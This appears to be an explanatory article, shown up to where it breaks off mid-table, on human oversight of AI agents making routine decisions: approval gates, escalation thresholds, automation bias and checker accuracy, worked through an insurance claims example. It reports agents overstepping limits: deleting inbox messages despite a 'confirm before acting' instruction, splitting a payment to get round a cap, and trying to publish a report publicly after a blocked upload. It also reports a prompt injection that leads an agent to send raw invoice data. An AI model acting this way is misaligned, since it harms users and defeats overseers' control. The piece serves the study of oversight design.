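# Human oversight of AI agents making routine decisions: review, logging, source tracing and sampling

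## Routine decisions handed to AI agents and the ways people supervise them

Human oversight of AI agents means monitoring software that acts on its own and stepping in when it goes wrong. It has become pressing as organisations hand agents many small decisions, such as whether to refund a purchase, pay an insurance claim, grant an employee access to a file or accept a change to a program. A few people are still responsible for the results. They cannot look closely at every case, so someone has to choose which cases they examine, and that choice largely determines which mistakes they find.

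### Agents, tool calls and routine decisions

IMDA, Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Most definitions include some ability to plan, decide and act independently, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Here, an AI agent means an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as querying a database, sending a message or making a payment.

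A tool call is a single action that the agent requests from another system, together with its inputs and the result that comes back. Tool calls let an agent send 190 euros through a payment system, whereas a language model without them could only advise a clerk to pay. IMDA mentions agents that pick the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong input, or call a tool that does not exist. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can choose its own steps. An agent that follows a fixed procedure has little autonomy, but it can still do a good deal of damage if it has access to the payment system.

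A routine decision is one of many similar, low-stakes decisions that an organisation makes under a standing policy. Errors in these decisions matter mainly when they are numerous or form a pattern. Management textbooks use an older term, "programmed decisions", for something similar. The free textbook publisher OpenStax describes these as repeated decisions for which people can write rules, because they know the criteria or can estimate them reasonably well. Such decisions may still be fairly complex.

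The definition has two difficulties. First, a case can belong to a routine category without being routine itself, such as a claim for a broken phone in which the customer mentions, in the free-text box, that it broke during an assault. Second, "small stakes" usually means small for the organisation, but a refused claim that is trivial to an insurer may be worth a week's groceries to the customer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, ties the strength of oversight to the risk for individuals and society, and says lower-risk processing may justify lighter approaches (EDPS, 2026).

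### A claims office with 10,000 decisions a week

An insurer's claims office might use agents to decide 10,000 small claims a week and have enough staff to review 400 of them, or 4%, carefully. If a careful review takes fifteen minutes, those 400 reviews take 100 hours, which is a week's work for not quite three people. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours and about 67 people, so the agents would save little or no work. If the existing staff looked at every claim instead, they would have 36 seconds for each.

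Taken one at a time, the claims hardly justify even the fifteen minutes. If the agents get 2% of claims wrong and a typical error costs 60 euros, reviewing a random claim saves 1.20 euros on average, far less than the reviewer's time costs. But if the agents also misread a clause of the insurance policy that affects 150 claims a week, at 60 euros each, the errors would cost 9,000 euros a week until someone noticed. A clerk who misread the clause would mishandle only their own claims, and a colleague might well object. Agents running on the same model and instructions are likely to repeat the error wherever the clause applies.

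*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on the automation of AI research, defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. For the claims office, the gap is smaller than the 9,600 unexamined claims, since most of those do not need a person's attention. It consists of the cases and patterns where a person would have changed something that mattered, and the office does not know in advance which they are.

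In one claim, a customer drops a phone and pays 240 euros for the repair. The insurance policy has an excess of 50 euros, which the customer bears, so the office owes 190 euros.

| Stage | What the agent does | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the claim arrives | Nothing yet | Write the rules, limit the agent's tools, cap its payments at 500 euros, test it on old claims |
| Receipt | Reads the form, photograph and repair invoice | Take over an unusual case that the system sends to staff (escalation) |
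| Checking | Queries the customer's cover and earlier claims | Watch the steps and pause the run |
| Decision | Subtracts 50 from 240 | Correct the figure before anything leaves the office |
| Payment request | Asks the payment system for 190 euros | Allow or refuse the payment at an approval gate, where the action waits for a person |
| After payment | Sends a letter; the action log, the stored record of what the agent did, remains | Review the file, re-decide it as part of an audit sample, or reopen it after a complaint |

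*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the information a person sees, the delay and the workload all depend on whether the person sets a goal, approves a plan, confirms a transaction or inspects a finished result. Someone who approved the general plan, "pay phone repairs less the excess", cannot catch an incorrect excess of 5 euros typed into one tool call. The person confirming the payment sees 190 euros and a name, and has to open the invoice to check the figure. A later reviewer can see the whole file, but only after the money has been sent.

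There is a case for concentrating oversight on the time before a payment is made. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. That seems right for a medical decision but less compelling for a phone repair, where the office can usually correct a payment later. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that some of an agent's consequential actions may be impossible to reverse. Even a wrongful refusal, which seems easy to reverse, stays in force if the customer pays for the repair instead of contesting it.

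Most of the 10,000 claims will therefore have to go through without a person approving them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends this for routine work that stays within declared limits, partly because too many approval requests make the reviews themselves worse. In human-in-the-loop review, a person checks each output before it goes out, while in human-on-the-loop monitoring, a person supervises the system's behaviour in aggregate. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, uses both terms. Real deployments mix the two, as in IMDA's account of how Dayos, an automation company, divided its internal IT requests. Its agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30% wait for an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which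 include security changes.

### Oversight and its neighbours

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, with the aim of reducing the risks of using it for a specific task. This is stricter than the loose use of "oversight" for almost any human presence near an automated system. Because the activity must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice something odd doesn't count. An organisation has to give somebody the job, with training and a place in its structure.

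Monitoring, on this account, is half of oversight. A manager who watches a chart of weekly payouts but has no power to stop the agents or get their rules changed is monitoring them but not yet overseeing them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw the boundary a little differently and treat performance monitoring as an extra duty that the same person may hold. The disagreement matters less than it might seem, since they also require the person to know what is going on and say that a mere observer is not enough.

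Their test of effectiveness has four conditions, which apply easily to the claims office. The reviewer needs causal power (she can stop or reverse the payment), epistemic access (she sees the invoice and knows the policy), self-control (she can keep her mind on the work) and fitting intentions (she wants to reach the right answer, not just clear the queue). An "override" button fails the first condition if nobody acts when she presses it.

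Review, which is narrower than oversight, means that a person examines a particular action or decision. It may happen before or after payment, and it may accomplish very little. *LAAF* distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and reasoning. An office could complete its 400 reviews every week without any of them being substantive.

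An audit looks back over the evidence to establish what happened and whether it complied with the rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this process from auditability, a property of the system, which means that it has kept enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to succeed. If the log records a payment but leaves out the excess that the agent applied, auditors have nothing to check the claim against, even if someone watched the agent live.

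Accountability concerns who must answer for the outcome. Nian and colleagues treat it as the goal of auditability and describe it as the ability to determine whether a system complied and to assign responsibility if it did not. Adding a reviewer does not shift that responsibility onto the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a loan-servicing agent that proposes to freeze customers' accounts, with one person approving three hundred proposals a day. That leaves 96 seconds for each over an eight-hour day. The organisation still answers for the frozen accounts, and the approvals are evidence that its oversight design failed. The book uses the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame without the authority or the information to prevent the harm. It also places the remedy earlier in the process,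 at the point where the agent based its plan on an inferred attribute of the customer, rather than with the reviewer at the end.

### Three failures that need different designs

IMDA lists erroneous, biased and unauthorised actions by agents as separate risks, along with data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Much of the confusion about how to supervise agents comes from treating all their mistakes as one kind, and the claims office shows why it is useful to separate them.

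A scattered error is a mistake with no pattern behind it. For example, the agent reads a smudged 240 on an invoice as 420 and overpays by 180 euros. Finding that error helps correct one claim but reveals little about others. The office mostly needs to know how often such errors happen. To estimate this, it needs an audit sample, which is a set of decisions drawn by a known rule and decided again by experts. An automated checker, a program or second AI model that examines the agent's actions, might also catch the mismatch between invoice and payment.

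Systematic bias is error that falls repeatedly on the same kind of case or person. For example, an agent might treat handwritten receipts as weak evidence and refuse the claims that rely on them, so that customers who use small repair shops repeatedly lose out. A careful reviewer who sees only one file might agree with the refusal, because the reason given sounds sensible. Someone who compares refusals across many claims can see the fault, which is why Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight of aggregate behaviour over days or weeks. IMDA discusses bias chiefly as unfairness between groups of people, but the definition used here also covers an agent that always underpays for cracked tablets, whoever owns them.

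An unauthorised action may still produce the correct result. Suppose a customer is owed 700 euros, above the agent's limit of 500, and the agent makes two payments of 350. A reviewer who checks the total finds nothing wrong. If this happens once in a week, a random sample of 400 claims has a 4% chance of including it, so sampling is a poor safeguard. Permissions work better here if the payment system enforces the limit per claim and not just per payment. IMDA prefers controls built into the system to instructions that tell an agent what not to do, especially for higher-risk actions.

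The categories can overlap. If the agent splits payments every week, the splitting is both an unauthorised action and a pattern. Classification is harder when staff forget to update a rule and the agent applies last year's excess to every claim. The agent has permission and has followed its instructions correctly, yet the customers' payments are all wrong in the same direction. This error can be detected in the same way as systematic bias, but the people who maintain the rules need to correct it.

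### Misplaced trust, fading attention and Bainbridge's argument

All these designs eventually rely on a person noticing something. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past. Sterz and colleagues quote the classic wording, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the claims office, someone might approve a wrong payment because the agent proposed it, or overlook a suspicious invoice because the agent didn't flag it.

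Laziness only partly explains why people defer to an AI agent. According to EDPS, a system's suggestion frames the options before the person starts to think, and people defer when the system seems more expert than they are. They may also fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Deference also usually produces the right decision. If the agent is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who always agrees with it is too, but that reviewer misses both of the errors that the review was meant to catch. EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

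People's attention declines when they spend a long time monitoring a stream in which very little happens. This is a separate problem from trusting the agent too much, which a reviewer can do while fully alert. Even a reviewer who distrusts the agent completely can lose focus. Shorter shifts could help with declining attention but would probably do little to reduce excessive trust.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge connected these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She starts from a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

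Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Yet operators are likely to take over when conditions are abnormal and they need more skill than usual, and automation has removed the easier work they would have practised on. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A claims office that stops deciding phone repair claims by hand could have the same problem once its experienced staff retire.

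Drawing on studies of vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the source instead, but someone must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem arises when the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator. Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task", because it is unclear on what basis the operator should judge its decisions.

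That conclusion is too strong for the claims office. Bainbridge's operators faced a running process, sometimes with seconds to act, whereas a claims reviewer can spend fifteen minutes on a finished claim and read the invoice. Bainbridge grants that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The insurer may also have brought in agents to decide claims faster and at lower cost, rather than because its staff judged them badly. In that case, an experienced adjuster remains a sound standard of comparison. The argument about practice still applies despite these differences. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift. For the claims office, that would mean having staff decide some claims from the original documents before they see the agent's decisions.

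## Approval before each action

An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person allows or refuses it. In the claims office, the agent requests a payment of 190 euros, and the payment system sends the money only if someone clicks "allow". Many coding agents, which write and run software, also wait for permission before they run a command or change a file.

Some arrangements look like gates but don't make the agent wait for approval. If a payment goes out after thirty seconds unless someone objects, the person has only a veto. A reviewer who ticks "don't ask again" approves a whole class of payments that she has not seen. Telling the agent to ask first is not a gate either, because the agent can still act without approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher instructed an agent to "confirm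 before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to, and nothing outside the agent blocked the deletions.

An approval gate stops a harmful action only if the reviewer sees what matters about the action, has the time and skill to judge it, is willing to refuse it, and can stop it by refusing. These conditions roughly match the four that Sterz and colleagues set out for effective oversight. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the gate would stop only about 66% of harmful actions.

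### What the reviewer sees

An approval prompt usually describes the next step, which may look harmless on its own. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier. The claims agent that splits a 700-euro payment in two poses the same problem, because the second request looks fine unless the prompt mentions the first.

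Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, six of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
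| The inputs, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log version, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence in any form. The benefit of assembling it is less certain. Compared with the plain log, assembled evidence reduced unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the assembled evidence or the plain log. Even with the best prompt, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

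Approval prompts in real use can be much less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

### Time and skill

Requiring approval before every payment would give the claims office's staff 36 seconds for each, slightly more than people took with the best prompt. In that time, they could read a prepared statement but not open the invoice and check it against the policy, and they would have no time left for more thorough reviews. If the agent also stopped for permission at earlier steps, staff would have a few seconds for each decision.

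Yan asked 113 American adults from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request (96 of 238).

Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, since people can be glad of a phone call they didn't ask for, and Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if it was harmless. This reasoning applies less to the twelve people who let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

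Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this experiment. Another 35 participants first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. The comparison is loose, because the rules determined which actions people saw and Yan recruited some of this group separately. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reviewers would judge well if the system asked them less often.

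### The willingness to refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Claude Code is its coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the displayed text had changed.

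Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many times the tester and the checker disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

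People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Six refusals are too few to establish a rate, but they offer little support for relying on a tired reviewer to catch what a checker misses.

The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the checker would also have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Its catch rate means little without the number of harmless actions it blocks, because a checker that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

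The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's refusal rate stayed flat. Repetition clearly mattered, but it cannot explain most of the failures, since roughly five in six testers approved the command even near the start. On these figures, shorter sessions alone would not make the approval step reliable.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to a claims office. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. The study also used shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Their effects can be hard to see, whereas an adjuster would more easily spot a payment of 19,000 euros for a cracked phone. Anthropic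 had an interest in the outcome, because it was announcing that the checker would replace prompts by default on several of its plans.

Surveys suggest that the problem also occurs outside the test environment, when people use agents in their own work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, about a third said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did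 not.

The workplace can also discourage refusal. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output stand. In the claims office, approving a payment might take one click, while refusing it means writing an explanation and dealing with an impatient customer.

### Reading the approval rate

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests, only slightly less than the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Someone who approves 97% refuses 30 requests in 1,000 but may still allow the harmful one.

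Other evidence can show whether reviewers are really checking proposals or approving them as a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they take effect. The claims office could add a few false payment requests to the queue each week and count how many its staff refuse. Anthropic's experiment used a similar test, with one planted command per person.

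Users' settings are more informative than the approval rate, because many people let agents act without asking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules, such as those allowing any command that runs Python code, were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of the 290 file mishap reports it analyzes to automatic approval.

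As they gain experience, some users seem to switch from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Watching helps only if users notice a problem before the action takes effect.

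Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those with automatic checks. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones.

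The difference held at every level of severity. The sessions came from real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But users were not randomly assigned to the two arrangements, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different or riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so 6.3% is not the share of all manually approved sessions that ended in serious harm.

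### Whether a refusal stops the agent

A reviewer's refusal works only if the system that carries out the action enforces it. An approval has to cover exactly what the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the recorded tool, file and recipient, and require a new check if any of them changes. If the claims agent gets approval for 190 euros and then requests a payment of 240, the payment system should reject it.

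A harder problem is that the agent may find another way to the same result. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site before an automated checker stopped it. That incident began with a technical failure, but a claims agent might respond to a refusal in a similar way, by splitting the payment. Unless the refusal covers the whole claim, the "refuse" button becomes what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to make a difference.

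### Plans, single actions and where to put a gate

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. That is plausible, but plans may also be wrong, or not to the user's taste, more often than single commands are. Users can also reject a plan to ask for a better one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some systems let people attach comments or changes to a plan, whereas the simplest prompts offer only "allow" and "deny".

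Even so, a plan is probably easier to judge than a command. It is usually in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. It comes before the agent has done the work, so changing course wastes little work. Users also see far fewer plans than commands. The available figures don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

Approving the plan is not enough, though. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Many trusted plans that looked plausible but contained flaws. Some also made good plans worse. On one task whose plan was already correct, the success rate was 89% to 95% when people left the plan alone and 75% to 82% when they could edit it. Of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan, 235 still ended in the wrong result, nearly half of those because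 the agent put a wrong input into a tool call. Current models would probably make fewer such errors, though the mistyped excess in the claims office was an error of this kind.

Checks partway through a task can catch some of these errors. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. An early check is useful when a mistake would spoil many later steps, which is more likely in a long dispute over liability than in a phone repair. However, the model minimises time rather than harm, so it may not place a check before a step that takes seconds but can't be undone.

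The case for approving each action individually remains strongest when actions are high-stakes, irreversible and rare. If nobody can reverse an action, a person has to catch any error beforehand, and if such actions are rare, the reviewer can spend fifteen minutes on each. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. It had earlier said that its checker was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems.

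Irreversible actions may well be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. If the same share of the office's 10,000 claims contained an irreversible action, carefully reviewing those 80 claims would take 20 of its 100 hours. The share in insurance could be quite different, and the office would have to work out its own list of irreversible actions, which might include payments to a bank account that someone changed the day before.

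Reviewers may stop paying attention even to rare prompts if nearly all of them are legitimate. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare, and a reviewer who has approved 80 sound requests every week for months has learned to expect that the next one will be sound too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said that they check requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges more carefully. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command when it arrived in an ordinary prompt. The approval prompt for an irreversible payment should therefore look different from routine prompts and show the invoice, the policy terms and earlier payments on the claim together. The office should also test this prompt with planted errors.

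## Choosing which decisions go to a person

Escalation means sending selected cases to a person while the rest proceed without one. An approval gate on every payment needs no selection, because a person has to answer each time. With escalation, no person reviews an unselected claim before it is paid. Escalation also differs from notification. If the agent pays a doubtful claim and emails a supervisor about it, the supervisor knows about the payment but didn't decide whether to make it.

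### Four triggers

| Trigger | Example in the claims office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The payment exceeds 500 euros or goes to a recently changed bank account | Ignores how likely the agent is to be wrong |
| Risk score | A statistical model puts the chance of error at 9% | Needs accurate estimates, even for unfamiliar claims |
| The agent's own request for help | The agent can't tell whether the policy covers water damage | Works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty |
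| An automated checker's objection | A second model finds that the payment exceeds the invoice | The checker may make the same mistake as the agent |

Fixed rules are the easiest to explain, and an agent can't use persuasion to get past one that the payment system enforces. They suit cases where an error would be very serious or irreversible, but they are much less useful against misunderstandings. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, which a fixed rule could require. But the most common reason they gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), compared with 34% who mentioned a risky or destructive command.

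A risk score can pick out a small claim that a fixed rule would ignore, but when errors are rare, most of its flags may be false. Suppose the agents get 200 of the 10,000 weekly claims wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 160 wrong claims and 490 correct ones, so about three in four flags are false, and the total of 650 exceeds the 400 claims that staff can review. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the same low precision when failures are rare. They recommend using such monitors to rank an agent's runs for review rather than to replace it.

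### What a review has to save

Whether a claim deserves a review depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the agent is wrong, the loss *L* if it is, the share *q* of wrong decisions that the reviewer spots and corrects, and the cost *k* of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the office pays *k* and still loses *L* whenever the agent is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *k* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Reviewing is cheaper when

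*p* × *L* × *q* > *k*, or equivalently *p* > *k* / (*L* × *q*).

With a loss of 300 euros, a catch rate of 0.6 and a review cost of 6 euros, the threshold is 6 / (300 × 0.6), or 3.3%. A claim with a 2% chance of error should go through without review, and one with a 5% chance should go to a person. For the more typical error of 60 euros, the threshold rises to 16.7%.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version for a reviewer who is always right. The agent should escalate when its chance of error is above the review cost divided by the error cost. For the same claim, that threshold is 2%. A less reliable reviewer therefore justifies fewer escalations, because a review that often misses the error is worth less. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds the cost of the agent's remaining work. If a person is going to take over a long case, handing it over early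 costs less than having the agent complete the remaining steps first.

If reviewers also wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions, at a cost of 300 euros each, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 4.9%. According to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the automated system on the cases it escalates. In their river-temperature study, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to break even. A claims office should therefore compare its staff with the agent on difficult claims, since the agent's average accuracy of 98% mostly reflects easy ones.

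The loss from a wrong decision can depend on which way it is wrong. Yu and colleagues assigned a loss of 100 to missing a day when the water was dangerously warm for salmon, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing once the chance of error reaches 1%, but a prediction of "dangerous" only at 33%. An insurer must similarly weigh wrongful payments against wrongful refusals. If it counts only its own losses, a wrongful refusal may appear to cost almost nothing, and the insurer will send very few refusals to staff for review, however much they matter to customers.

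Under the rule, a system can even escalate nothing. In one test in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), expert review cost more than the expected loss from accepting any of the model's answers, so the system escalated none of them, and about a third were wrong. That was the right choice for the costs the researchers had entered, so anyone using the rule first has to justify the costs they enter.

Yu and colleagues prove that when more claims pass the threshold than staff can review, the cheapest policy is to review those with the largest expected savings. If 900 claims pass and staff can review 400, the office reviews the top 400, and its effective threshold is above 3.3%. If only 250 pass, the office can use the other 150 reviews for something else.

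### Selective classification and learning to defer

Two research traditions study how a system should choose the cases it leaves to people. In selective classification, a model decides the cases it is confident about and abstains from the rest. Designers trade coverage, the share of cases the model decides, against the error rate on those cases. If the claims agents abstain from 400 of 10,000 claims, and those 400 contain 80 of their 200 errors, coverage is 96% and the error rate on the remaining 9,600 falls from 2% to 1.25%. In an older version, Chow's rule, the model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold that depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention.

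Learning to defer also takes the person's abilities into account. Suppose the photograph on a claim is too blurred for anyone to read. Selective classification would send the claim to a reviewer because the agent is unsure, but a system that has learned to defer might not, because the reviewer can't read the photograph either. It might instead escalate a claim that the agent is fairly sure about, if the claim comes from a local repair shop that staff know and they almost always judge its invoices correctly.

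Learning to defer needs good data on both the agent and the reviewers. Yu and colleagues compared several methods on the same river-temperature predictions. Their own risk score, which combined six kinds of signal, ranked errors slightly better than the model's confidence alone, but Chow's rule had a lower loss, at 0.416 review units a day against 0.567. The risk score had to identify cases near a 1% chance of error from only 1,195 days of data, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for Chow's rule. Two adapted learning-to-defer methods had losses above 1.0, though using simulated experts and a fixed prediction model put them at some disadvantage.

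The results come from one river and one set of costs, but they are a good reason for the claims office to try a simple rule first. Yu and colleagues met a more serious problem when they moved the system to ten other river stations, where a check for unfamiliar data flagged every case for review. Sending every case to review was the cheapest policy at eight stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. An insurer that began covering electric bicycles might face the same problem if its system correctly flagged every bicycle claim as unfamiliar but gave staff no way to decide which ones to read first.

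### How much reviewers can take on

So far the catch rate has been a fixed number. If it falls as reviewers get tired, each escalation makes the later ones less useful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a formula for the reviewer's reliability *r* after *ℓ* reviews:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. Each review after that lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.6, at the 45th review, which is the catch rate in the earlier example, and 0.2 at the 65th. For a loss of 300 euros and a review cost of 6 euros, the escalation threshold would rise from 2% for a fresh reviewer to 3.3% at the 45th review and 10% at the 65th.

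Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many difficult cases. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, and the simulation varied how many actions were escalated.

| Reviewer capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
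| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

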